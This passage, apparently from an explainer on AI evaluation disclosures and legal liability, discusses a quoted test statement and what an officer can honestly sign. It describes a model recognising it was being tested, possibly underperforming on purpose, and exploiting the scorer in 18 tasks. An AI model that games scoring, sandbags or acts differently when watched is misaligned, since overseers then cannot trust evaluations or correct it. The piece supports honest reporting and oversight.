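> In its written reasoning, the model mentioned a test in 60 of the 150 tasks. It solved 15 of those and 48 of the other 90. We do not know whether recognising the test changed its results. The model tried to exploit the scoring in 18 tasks, which we counted as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the total to 81, above the threshold of 75. The ranges in item 4 assume that the model did its best. We read every log and trained a copy of the model on similar tasks to look for hidden ability, but we did not examine the model's internals.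 This statement lapses if later tests or real use show that the model can do substantially better.

Her fifth item, on what the report might have omitted, should now also cover any evidence that the model recognised the test, deliberately underperformed or exploited the scorer.

She can sign this version because it describes what her team saw and identifies what they don't know. To add that the model has not crossed the threshold, she also needs a framework that defined cheating as failure before the test. If the framework doesn't cover cheating, the result depends on a choice the company made after seeing the scores, and she should leave that sentence out.

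If she knows about the problem and signs the old statement anyway, her company would have difficulty claiming California's exception for honest and reasonable statements. Given the measurements published in 2026, a company that never checks for evaluation awareness would also have difficulty defending its testing as reasonable.

Sometimes the test is inconclusive. If the model had mentioned being tested in 140 of the 150 tasks, the remaining ten would provide very little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The framework should then require the extra safeguards by default. Otherwise the developer would benefit from running a test that its model easily recognises.
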